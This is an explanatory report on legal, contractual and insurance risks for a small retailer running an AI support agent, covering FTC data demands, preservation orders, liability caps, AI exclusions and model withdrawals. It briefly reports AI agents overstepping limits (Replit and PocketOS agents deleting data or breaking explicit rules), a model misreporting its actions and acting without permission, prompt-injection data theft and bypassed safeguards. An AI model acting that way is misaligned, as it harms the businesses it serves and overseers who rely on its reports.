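Once the FTC has the material, 15 U.S.C. 57b-2 restricts what the agency can do with it. Outsiders cannot obtain it through a freedom of information request. The FTC can give it to Congress and to other federal and state law enforcement agencies that certify they will keep it confidential. The FTC can also use it in court, where the company that supplied it can ask for a protective order. The legal rights over the material belong mainly to that company. If a retailer's customer list were among OpenAI's documents, the retailer would depend on OpenAI to defend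 it. In its standard instructions, the FTC also tells recipients to contact its lawyers before sending sensitive personal information, which gives the provider a chance to remove names first.

Such disclosures have been rare for a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* records 75 requests for content in the second half of 2025. OpenAI disclosed data from 84 accounts in response to 62 of them. The figures do not separate businesses from consumers.

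Because of the demands, OpenAI and Anthropic may still hold some logs they would otherwise have deleted in November. The FTC normally tells recipients to suspend routine deletion of relevant material, and both companies reserve the right to keep data longer when the law requires it. Neither has said it is keeping logs longer, but a 2025 court order made OpenAI do so on a large scale.

### The preservation order in the New York Times case

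The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence and worried that OpenAI was deleting conversations in which users had obtained the publishers' articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to erase.

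The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without zero data retention. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API requests made under zero data retention. Team was a business plan, so paying for a business product did not guarantee an exemption.

OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The parties later agreed to end the duty to preserve new data as of 26 September 2025, and Wang approved the agreement on 9 October. OpenAI went back to its normal deletion periods for new data. It still had to keep the data it had already set aside and preserve data from certain accounts the publishers identified.

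For a retailer using the API without zero data retention, the order would have required keeping 136 days of new conversations plus up to 30 days of existing logs. At 500 conversations a day, that is about 83,000 conversations instead of the usual 15,000. The retailer was not a party to the case and had done nothing wrong, but it could not have kept any promise to erase support chats within 30 days.

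The publishers could not read everything OpenAI stored. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order on 5 January 2026. According to OpenAI, the sample came from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, before the preservation order, and included none from business or API customers. The known harm to API customers was that OpenAI kept their data longer than they expected, which left it exposed to later demands or a breach.

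### The Mixpanel breach

Zero data retention would not have helped against the breach that OpenAI disclosed on 26 November 2025. Mixpanel, an analytics company, measured for OpenAI how people used the website where API customers manage their accounts. On 9 November, Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had exported data from its systems. It gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI told customers the next day.

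The data included API account holders' names, email addresses, approximate locations, account identifiers and browser details. It did not include prompts, replies, passwords, payment details or API keys (the secret codes that let software use an account). OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

The retailer's shoppers would have been unaffected, but its engineer's details could have been in the export. A thief could use them to write a convincing email in OpenAI's name asking the engineer to "confirm" an API key, and then use the key to run up charges or read stored files. Promises about customer content give little protection here, because providers treat account details as a separate kind of data. The retailer can reduce the risk by using a shared work address for the account, requiring a second login step, and never sending a key by email.

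### Keeping the privacy policy true

Before the retailer had an agent, it wrote in its privacy policy, "We never share your personal information with third parties." That statement became false, and potentially deceptive under Section 5, when the first prompt went to the provider. A promise to delete support chats after seven days is also false if the provider keeps them for 30.

OpenAI's addendum also requires the retailer to guarantee that it has given people all legally required privacy notices. An outdated policy could therefore break the contract as well as mislead shoppers, depending on which notices apply. But OpenAI agrees not to sell the data, so the retailer can keep saying that it doesn't sell customers' information, as long as its other vendors don't cause it to.

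An accurate replacement might read: "Our support assistant uses an AI model run by another company. We send that company your messages and the order details it needs. It normally deletes them within 30 days, but may keep them longer for safety or legal reasons." The engineer should first confirm that the agent doesn't use any feature that stores data until someone deletes it.

Changing the page may not be enough for customers who gave their data under the old promise. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading products. The company had promised not to share customers' information but rented it to marketers. It then revised its policy and applied the new version to data it had already collected, which the FTC alleged was unfair. Sending an order to a provider that is allowed to use it only to answer the customer is far less intrusive than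 renting out a mailing list. Still, the retailer should email existing customers about the change rather than rely on them to notice it.

### Overseeing providers and vendors

The FTC's Safeguards Rule adds specific duties for financial institutions outside banking, such as mortgage brokers, tax preparers and car dealers that arrange loans. It also covers shops that issue their own credit cards, but not those that only accept other companies' cards. A retailer that starts lending to shoppers regularly should get advice on whether the rule applies to it.

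A covered business must choose service providers that can protect customer information, require them by contract to do so, and reassess them periodically. The rule defines a service provider as a company that receives the information while serving the business directly. If the business uses OpenAI or Anthropic through an application vendor, its duty to oversee service providers applies most clearly to the vendor, so its contract should require the vendor to impose equivalent protections on the AI company.

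The FTC applied the rule in 2020 to Ascension Data & Analytics, which processed mortgage documents. Ascension hired a vendor to scan the documents, and the vendor left the text of tens of thousands of people's documents on a cloud server without a password for about a year. The FTC alleged that Ascension had a policy for checking vendors but had not followed it with this one, and Ascension settled.

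Businesses outside the rule can face similar claims under Section 5. In 2014, GMR Transcription Services settled allegations that it had failed to make a contractor protect audio files and transcripts, some of which contained medical information and appeared in search engine results. GMR had also given assurances about security, which made its position worse.

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow customers to audit them under certain conditions and at the customer's expense, but a proper audit could cost a substantial part of the retailer's $72,000 annual bill. Reading the provider's independent security report once a year is more realistic for a small business. The business should also track changes to the list of subcontractors that handle customers' data, because it has 30 days to object to a new one at OpenAI and 15 under Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025).

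### Finding a mismatch

Contracts and settings pages won't show copies of data that the retailer has forgotten about. The engineer can find many of them in an afternoon by tracing an invented customer's data.

1. **Follow an unusual name.** The engineer creates a record for "Quillon Marrowby", complains about a kettle through the live chat, and searches for the name in every system the retailer can open. It should appear in the chat log and payment account. If it also turns up in an error-reporting service, that company belongs in the table of copies.
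2. **Read what the agent sends.** One complete set of requests will show whether the lookup returns an address or old orders that the agent doesn't need.
3. **Check the features and the account.** If the retailer has zero data retention, the engineer compares the features in the agent's code with the provider's current exclusions. Anthropic enables the arrangement separately for each organisation, and OpenAI lets customers switch it off for a single project, so the agent may be running under an account that lacks it.
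4. **Delete the customer.** The manager handles a deletion request from Quillon Marrowby in the usual way and repeats the search after 30 days. The retailer cannot search the provider's internal logs, so for those it has to rely on the contract.
5. **Ask employees where they paste complaints.** They will answer more honestly if the manager offers an approved tool and promises not to punish past use.
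6. **Compare the results with the privacy policy.** For every company or storage period that the policy gets wrong, the retailer has to change either the text or the flow of data. If the error-reporting service has been collecting customers' names for no purpose, it should stop sending them and ask the service to delete the old reports.

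## Reading the contract and the insurance policy

Suppose the retailer puts off the changes to its agent's login and refund limit. Then, in one night, the agent pays out $120,000 in wrong refunds, and someone uses prompt injection to copy all 40,000 customer records. The retailer's contract with the provider and its insurance determine how much of that loss it can recover.

### The providers' standard terms

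A business that pays $72,000 a year will normally have to accept the provider's standard terms. Anthropic's are in its Commercial Terms of Service. OpenAI's are in its Services Agreement and its *Service terms* (2026), and the *Service terms* prevail if the two conflict. OpenAI has replaced the May 2025 Services Agreement with a version dated 1 January 2026. The newer version keeps the liability cap, the exclusion of indirect losses and the right to suspend customers, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page by ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. Customers should check the other clauses in the version they accepted.

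| | OpenAI (agreement of May 2025, service terms of November 2026) | Anthropic (current terms) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Customer answers for all activity under its account | Customer answers for all activity under its account |
| Supervision | Customer must set limits for agentic features and review their actions | Customer must judge where human review is appropriate |
| Warranty | Service will match its documentation in all material respects; otherwise "as is" | "As is", with no promise of accuracy |
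| Provider's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims related to its application, its content or a breach of the agreement | Claims related to its data or to prohibited uses |
| Liability cap | What the customer paid in the 12 months before the event | Fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months |
| Grounds for suspension | Legal requirement, breach, security emergency | Legal bar, breach, risk to the service, materially higher costs, loss of a necessary supplier |
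| Changes to terms | At least 30 days' notice if OpenAI considers the change material | 30 days' notice |

Either company can change its terms faster when the law requires it.

OpenAI added its clause on agents on 30 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas. The clause covers OpenAI's own autonomous agents, called "dots", and related features, and makes the customer "responsible for actions they take", including purchases. It may not apply to the retailer, which built its agent through the API, but the older terms have much the same effect. They make the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs", and a tool call that orders a refund is an output. Anthropic's terms have no separate clause on agents, but the customer's responsibility for its account is broad enough to include them.

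Anthropic also requires customers to tell their users to check factual statements before relying on them. The retailer warns on its help page that the assistant can make mistakes, but it needs to add a sentence asking shoppers to check important facts. That would satisfy the contract, but it might not defeat a claim like Jake Moffatt's against Air Canada.

OpenAI's warranty may give the retailer a claim if a documented feature doesn't work, such as a setting meant to restrict which tools the agent can call. It doesn't help if the model misreads the refund policy, because OpenAI doesn't promise accurate outputs. The law firm Clifford Chance points out in *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) that such disclaimers can leave a customer with the whole loss even if it configured its agent correctly.

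A single shopper could also get the retailer suspended, since Anthropic may act if "any User" breaks its usage rules, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. Both providers promise reasonable efforts to give notice, but neither guarantees notice before a suspension.

### Why a copyright indemnity does not cover a leak

Both providers offer an indemnity, a promise to cover a customer's losses, but only for intellectual property claims. If the agent writes a kettle description that copies a rival's text and the rival sues, the provider may have to defend the retailer and pay the judgment. The liability cap does not apply in that case.

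This protection has gaps even for copyright. OpenAI's indemnity doesn't cover outputs that the customer used in combination with products OpenAI did not supply. An agent always works with other software, so OpenAI could raise this exclusion often. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower because it applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination. If an agent copies a product description, its connection to a payment system shouldn't trigger the exclusion, because that connection didn't cause the copying.

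If the agent deletes the retailer's database, the loss is the retailer's own, and there is no outside claim for the provider to defend. If the agent leaks a customer's address, the customer may sue, but over privacy or negligence rather than copyright. In both cases the retailer would have to bring an ordinary claim for damages against the provider, subject to the cap. Anthropic also excludes any payment for lost data.

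The indemnity the retailer gives the vendor is more likely to matter. A shopper whose address leaked could sue OpenAI as well as the retailer. OpenAI's terms require the retailer to cover OpenAI's legal costs and damages in claims related to a "Customer Application", which would include the support agent, and the cap does not limit what the retailer owes. Under Anthropic's terms, the retailer must cover claims related to data it supplied, which could include the leaked record. It does not have to cover a claim to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of contract or violation of law.

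### What the retailer could recover

If notifying each customer costs $5, the loss from the bad night is:

$120,000 + (40,000 × $5) = $320,000

The $5 is an assumption. State laws often don't require notice when only names, addresses and orders leak, but the retailer might decide to tell everyone anyway.

Both caps equal the last 12 months' fees, so a retailer that has paid for a full year could recover at most $72,000 and would bear the remaining $248,000. After only three months, it could recover at most $18,000 and would bear $302,000. If the failure came from a beta feature, OpenAI would owe nothing, while Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability to $1,000 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is less. The engineer should check whether the agent's payment functions depend on anything labelled "beta" or "preview".

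The retailer would probably recover nothing, because an employee's mistake in the refund policy caused the wrong refunds and the retailer's own login exposed the records. Even if the provider were at fault, it could argue that the cost of notices is an indirect loss, which both contracts exclude. OpenAI's contract lifts that exclusion if OpenAI breaches its security or confidentiality duties, but the cap still applies. So if thieves broke into OpenAI and took the retailer's stored conversations, the retailer could claim for the notices but would get no more than $72,000.

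OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, but they limit liability only as far as the law allows. California law governs both contracts for American customers, and the state's supreme court confirmed in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that a contract cannot limit damages for willful injury. A model's misreading of a refund policy is very unlikely to count as willful injury.

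Disputes go to arbitration after an informal resolution period of 45 days at Anthropic or 60 at OpenAI. The retailer could spend much of a $72,000 award on lawyers. A $2,000 daily refund limit would have prevented $118,000 of the loss, which is more than either provider could owe under its cap.

### Buying through a cloud platform or a vendor

A retailer that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock pays Amazon and must follow Amazon's terms as well as Anthropic's. Anthropic takes no responsibility for the cloud platform. If an agent fails because Amazon's service returned an error, the retailer would have to claim against Amazon, subject to Amazon's liability limits. The retailer should also ask whether money paid to Amazon counts towards Anthropic's liability cap, which depends on fees paid for Anthropic's services.

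OpenAI expressly denies outsiders any rights under its customer agreements, so a retailer that buys its agent from an application vendor can normally claim only against the vendor. The vendor may also cap its liability at a year's fees. With that cap, a retailer paying $12,000 a year for the product would bear at least $308,000 of the $320,000 loss. OpenAI's liability to the vendor would have a single cap for the vendor's whole account, even if the same fault harmed hundreds of the vendor's customers.

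Other companies' terms can add to the retailer's responsibility. PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk* quotes Chase bank's terms, which hold a person or business that uses an agent "responsible for any actions or errors", even if the agent exceeds its authority. A retailer whose agent logs in to its bank account could therefore owe the bank for something the agent did against the retailer's instructions.

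Public examples of a provider or vendor accepting liability for an agent's actions are hard to find. State of AI, an online collection of industry notes, lists no major AI vendor with a published indemnity for output errors. When The Register asked large software companies who is responsible for an agent's costly mistake, Microsoft and SAP declined to comment and four others did not respond, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). These companies may still accept liability in private contracts.

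In the closest public case, in July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, despite instructions to change nothing. Replit's chief executive apologised and offered Lemkin a refund, which is different from agreeing to pay for the damage. A court may still hold a vendor liable to people outside the contract. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screened them for employers. Workday denies the claims.

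### Which insurance policies might pay

Until recently, insurers often covered AI losses by default because their policies did not mention AI. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) calls this "silent AI" and compares it with the early years of hacking losses, before insurers excluded them from general policies and sold separate cyber cover.

The retailer's bad night shows how differently its policies might respond. On typical wording, the likely results are:

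| Policy | Wrong refunds, $120,000 | Notice to customers, $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | No, because nobody suffered injury or property damage | Unlikely |
| Cyber | Doubtful, because nobody broke in | Likely, if the copying counts as a data breach |
| Professional liability or technology errors and omissions | No, because the loss is the retailer's own | Unlikely, though it might cover customers' claims |
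| Crime | Only if fraud caused the loss and the policy covers deceived software | No |
| Specialist AI policy | Only if it covers the retailer's own losses | Depends on the wording |

Most businesses already have **general liability** insurance, which would help if the agent gave a shopper kettle repair instructions that caused a burn. It can also cover defamation, such as the agent telling one customer that another is a thief. Since January 2026, however, insurers have been able to exclude both kinds of claim with standard wording from Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts the forms that many American insurers use.

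Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes three optional forms:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 applies to separate policies for products and completed work, and excludes bodily injury and property damage.

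The forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can "create content or responses", which clearly describes the support agent. The words "arising out of" are harder to apply. If a faulty kettle burned a customer and the agent had written its product description, the insurer might argue that the injury arose partly from AI. The retailer would answer that the kettle would have burned the customer no matter who wrote the description. Courts have yet to settle such disputes. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance cases, told Insurance Journal that there was no bellwether case (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

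Nobody seems to know how many policies contain these exclusions. A founder of Testudo, which sells AI insurance and would benefit from the exclusions, predicted that 95 per cent of insurers would adopt them immediately. By July 2026 McMullin had seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the forms, but Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. McMullin noted that broad exclusions could drive customers away, because nearly every business now uses AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that most clients haven't checked their cover. The retailer can check by looking for "CG 40 47" in the list of endorsements attached to its policy.

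**Cyber policies** are the most likely to pay for the notices, and they commonly cover investigations, legal costs and lost business after an attack. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) that existing cover may still apply if an autonomous system causes a recognised event such as a data breach.

Most cyber policies are written for security events. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that an agent can cause a loss without one by using access that the business deliberately gave it. The wrong refunds happened this way. The law firm Reed Smith also warns in *Navigating cyber risk* that most cyber policies refer to unauthorised access by a person, so a policyholder should check that an attack by an AI system would count.

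Insurers' public statements are more reassuring than some of their policies. QBE told Reuters in August that its cyber insurance still covers losses if AI leads to a conventional cyber incident. But in April the Financial Times reported that QBE and Beazley were tightening limits on some AI-related claims, according to Life Insurance International. QBE had set a lower maximum for "LLM jacking", in which criminals use a company's AI model at its expense. A thief who stole the retailer's API key could run up that kind of bill. Some insurers are also discussing exclusions for losses caused when an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision.

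**Professional liability** insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, pays for claims by others that a business did its work badly. It suits an application vendor better than a shop. Some policies now exclude AI much more broadly than Verisk's forms do. The insurer Berkley has an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. It applies even if the policyholder fails to notice that somebody else's content came from AI. A vendor with that exclusion might have no insurance for the product it sells, so the retailer should ask to see the vendor's policy.

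### Policies written for AI

Specialist policies are meant to fill these gaps. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists Munich Re, Armilla, Corgi, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker among the sellers. They offer limits from $2 million to $50 million, and annual premiums range from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand.

Testudo designed its policy for businesses that use other companies' AI, such as customer service chatbots. Independent Agent lists cover for injury, property damage, others' financial losses from AI errors, intellectual property claims and unintentional disclosure of protected information. The disclosure cover could help if shoppers sued over the leak. But the listed cover is for liability to other people, so it would not reimburse the retailer for refunds it paid by mistake. Testudo also excludes developers that customise a model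 for a specific application. The retailer built its own agent, so it should get written confirmation that it qualifies.

The startup Harbor raised $10 million to offer software that monitors a company's agents and blocks harmful actions, along with insurance for the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Blocking a bad refund is better than claiming for it afterwards, but the retailer would give Harbor access to its agent's activity, and therefore probably to customers' data.

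These products are new, and insurers have few past claims to base prices on. The sellers also have an interest in describing ordinary policies as inadequate. In Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Erin Kenneally argues that many companies have lost AI cover without knowing it, and Kenneally's company sells underwriters evidence for pricing that risk. The retailer can still easily check the warning against its own policy.

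The value of a policy depends on how well the retailer has limited its agent. Suppose a policy costs $3,000 a year and would pay $190,000 of the notice bill after a $10,000 deductible. It would break even if such a leak happened about once in 63 years. Once the engineer restricts the agent's login to one customer's record at a time, a leak of all 40,000 records should be much rarer than that, which would make the premium harder to justify for this risk alone.

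Underwriters look at the same controls. Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* reports that they are watching how much access agents have and what safeguards apply before an agent acts. The retailer must describe these controls accurately. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy, alleging that the manufacturer had misstated its use of multi-factor login. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy. A retailer that reports a daily refund limit it hasn't set up could also lose its cover.

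### What a small customer can negotiate

OpenAI and Anthropic have little reason to rewrite their liability terms for a customer paying $72,000 a year, but the retailer may be able to keep its current terms. Under the OpenAI agreement, later changes generally don't apply to an order form already signed by both sides, but this protection doesn't cover orders placed through the website. Large buyers can get stronger protection against changes. In its 2024 terms for US government customers, OpenAI agreed that material changes to its policies would apply only if the customer accepted them, although using a new service counted as acceptance.

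A smaller application vendor may be more flexible, especially before the first contract. The most valuable request is a separate, higher liability cap for data leaks and losses from the vendor's own mistakes. The retailer should also request proof of insurance to back that cap, because a $500,000 promise from a startup with no money is worth little. It should ask for logs of the agent's actions too, since without them it may be unable to prove whose mistake caused a loss. The Australian law firm Lander & Rogers recommends requiring suppliers to keep such logs for a set period. A vendor that won't raise its cap may still agree to keep logs, since they also help it defend itself.

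The retailer can ask its insurer for a narrower AI exclusion. The insurance broker Gallagher suggests in *What construction companies should know* that businesses explore "carve-backs", which restore part of the excluded cover. For example, the retailer might ask its insurer to keep covering injuries from faulty products even if AI wrote the product description. The best time to ask is before renewal, when the retailer can still compare other insurers.

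The retailer must avoid or absorb the rest. It can keep beta features away from payments and treat small mistakes as a running cost. If the agent wrongly refunds $300 a month but saves $4,000 in staff time, the retailer may reasonably accept the loss without insuring against it.

### Who should bear the loss

The argument for leaving losses with deployers is that they have more control over the risk. One business might use a model to recommend a kettle while another uses the same model to pay suppliers, and the provider often can't tell how much money is at stake. The retailer knows how much it could lose and can set a $2,000 limit with a little engineering work. If providers paid for every loss, they would have to charge careful customers more to cover the losses of careless ones.

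But a deployer cannot inspect or retrain the model. The provider sees failures across many customers, and one correction can protect all of them. A liability cap equal to a year's fees gives the provider less financial reason to make that correction, because it owes the retailer no more for a $320,000 loss than for a $72,000 one. The blog post *The Indemnification Gap* (TianPan.co, 2026) argues that such caps made sense for dashboards, where a person saw a wrong number before anyone acted on it, but not for agents that act without review. The usual reply, that the deployer chose to remove the reviewer, is fair for the retailer's refunds, but less so if the provider advertised the product as needing no supervision.

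In *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), the law firm Faegre Drinker suggests that vendors could run agents as a service instead of licensing the technology. A vendor that sells completed refunds and controls the agent's permissions has the knowledge and the means to prevent mistakes. It would charge more, and the retailer would have to give it more control over the payment system.

Dividing losses by cause would be fairer than the current terms. The retailer should pay for the overnight refunds, because it had set no daily limit and its employee wrote the faulty policy. If the same agent had worked correctly for months and then started ignoring its instructions after the provider changed the model, the provider should pay much more of the loss. The PocketOS case falls in between, because the model broke explicit rules but the company had left a powerful token where the model could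 access it.

Providers have good reason to refuse unlimited liability, even for their own mistakes. If a faulty update caused a $320,000 loss at each of 10,000 customers, the total would be $3.2 billion. A higher cap for failures the provider caused would be more realistic. If that cap were three years' fees, the retailer could recover up to $216,000, provided it could prove that the model, not its own refund policy, was at fault.

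## Preparing for a model to be withdrawn or restricted

A provider's terms let it suspend a customer, who must then manage without the service. A business that relies on an agent therefore needs another way to answer its shoppers. The FTC investigation is unlikely to lead to a model being withdrawn soon, but another part of the government had one withdrawn within hours in June 2026.

### What the FTC would need to stop a product

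A civil investigative demand takes nothing off the market. OpenAI and Anthropic can keep selling every model while they answer the FTC's questions.

The FTC needs an order to force a company to stop a sale. It can ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction if it has reason to believe the company is breaking the law or about to. The judge considers how likely the FTC is to win and whether the order would serve the public interest. The FTC can also bring a case before its own administrative judge, which often takes a year or more, and the company can appeal to a federal court. A company may also accept a restriction in a consent order.

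The FTC has removed AI models this way before. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company it accused of misleading users about facial recognition, and Everalbum had to delete the recognition models it had built with users' photos. A general-purpose model would be harder to remove. Many businesses with no part in the alleged violation depend on it, so a judge would probably prefer a narrower remedy. The current FTC also set aside the Rytr order, partly because the order burdened AI innovation. An FTC order that cuts off the retailer's model in the next few months looks very unlikely.

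### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, it received a government directive barring foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

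The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, so customers were without it for almost 19 days. Some organisations got Mythos 5 back sooner. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first cleared it for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic says weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws. Ordinary customers had done nothing to cause the withdrawal and had no time to prepare for it.

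The damage was limited because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept running. A retailer on Opus 4.8 would have noticed nothing, but one whose software automatically adopted the newest model could have lost its agent just before a weekend. The law firm Greenberg Traurig singles out that arrangement in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* and advises companies to check model names, aliases and routing rules for hidden links to a suspended model. The engineer should name an exact model version in the agent's settings and ask the email marketing vendor which model its assistant uses.

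When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had also added a filter that sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Anthropic admitted that the filter would block harmless coding requests more often. Some users complained that the model had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The retailer's coding agent could therefore run on two different models in one afternoon. Its support agent is less likely to trigger the filter because customer complaints rarely resemble hacking requests.

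### New models that arrived late

The other interruptions of 2026 delayed models that customers did not yet have. OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 series for weeks after the US government raised security concerns. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that the series would go on sale on 9 July. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), and the model came out in September.

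On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called this a delay, while *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the release. Zeff's description fits what followed, because OpenAI's next Astra model was GPT-6.2, released on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

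OpenAI's reasons matter to businesses that use agents. Its head of safety systems told Zeff that GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest about what it had done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A support agent with those faults might issue an unapproved refund and then deny having issued it. Customers who had planned an October upgrade were probably better off waiting.

In the most recent case, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz,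 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Customers keep the models they already have, including Fable 5.2.

If a new model is delayed, the retailer misses only the improvements it was hoping for. The manager can prepare for a delay by never promising shoppers or the board a feature that depends on an unreleased model. Losing a model already in use is more serious, because shoppers will still write in that evening and may get no reply.

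### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Some customers may have to stop using a model that still works. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. *Fable's Return and Fallout* states that the Defense Department and its partners could no longer use Anthropic's products after that.

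That description of what contractors had to do is too broad. Anthropic argued that the label could legally cover only work under defence contracts, which would leave a contractor free to use Claude elsewhere in its business. It also sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, and Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts while that case continued. Contractors therefore had to keep Claude out of defence work, while the effect on their other work was in dispute. A contractor should take current legal advice before relying on Anthropic's reading.

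The retailer sells kettles to the public, so the label never applied to it. If it won a contract to supply a military base, it would have to check the contract's terms on AI. Switching to an older Claude model would not help, because the label covered Anthropic as a whole rather than one model.

### Choosing a fallback

The simplest fallback is an older model from the same provider, which would have been enough in June. This fallback fails if the provider suspends the retailer's account or has a general outage. The table compares it with the alternatives, using illustrative costs.

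| Fallback | Extra cost to the retailer | Time to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, same provider | A day of testing | Minutes |
| Second provider | $8,000 for two weeks of engineering, then charges for use | Minutes if ready; about two weeks if not |
| Open-weight model run by the retailer | $14,600 a month while running, plus engineering | Several weeks if not ready |
| Another model on a cloud platform | Charges for use, plus testing | Minutes if the agent already runs there |
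| Employees | $200 a day | The same day, if they have logins and know the rules |

**A second provider** would cost the retailer less to use for 19 days than the $8,000 it takes to set up. The retailer pays its current provider $72,000 a year for about 500 conversations a day, or roughly 40 cents each. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. Rojas lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens sent to it and $40 per million it produces, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at a quarter of those prices. If a conversation uses 35,000 tokens of input and 3,000 of output, it costs 40 cents on Astra and 10 cents on Sol. The 9,500 conversations over 19 days would then cost $3,800 or $950, and the retailer would not also pay its first provider for them unless its contract set a minimum. Most of the expense is the engineer's time, including a few hours whenever the agent gets a new task.

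The developer of an **open-weight model** publishes its files so that anyone can run a copy. The developer cannot switch that copy off, though a government could still forbid its use. A large model might need eight specialised chips. Renting them around the clock at an assumed $2.50 an hour each would cost $14,600 a month (8 × $2.50 × 730 hours), more than twice the retailer's present bill. A smaller model would be cheaper but might make more mistakes. The business would also need someone to repair the system at night and add filters against misuse. Running an open-weight model makes sense for a hospital group with its own technical staff, but rarely for a shop.

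**A cloud platform** does not protect a customer when a model is withdrawn. In June, customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft also lost Fable 5, and Anthropic restored its own services first. The wait for the cloud services was probably short, since GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* includes them in the restoration. A platform may, however, offer several developers' models under one contract and login, so the engineer can prepare a replacement without opening another account.

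**Employees** can cover for the agent if the retailer reduces the number of questions they have to answer. Most of the 500 daily conversations ask where a parcel is, and a link to the courier's tracking page would answer those. If 60 shoppers a day have complaints and each takes eight minutes, that is eight hours of work, or $200 at $25 an hour. Customers who write in the evening would wait until morning for a reply. Employees also need to remember how to issue a refund, so the manager should have each of them handle a few complaints every month.

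The retailer should start with an older model and trained employees, which together cost very little. A second provider is worth the money if several days of slow answers would lose more than $8,000 in sales, as they might in December.

### Why another model may behave differently

An engineer adjusts an agent's instructions over months until one model does what the business wants, but another model may interpret the same instructions differently. If they say to "be generous with regular customers", one model might offer $10 off the next order and another might refund the full price of a kettle. Models also differ in how they call tools and in what they refuse to discuss, so a cautious one might decline to answer a shopper who mentions a burn.

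Little evidence has been published on moving a working business agent between providers, but related tests have found that models can respond differently to the same prompt. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, and one model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points. Formats that worked well on one model often did not on another. Those models were small and are now old, so the effect may be much weaker today. But in Kouremetis's tests, newer models also reacted differently from one another to the same written warnings.

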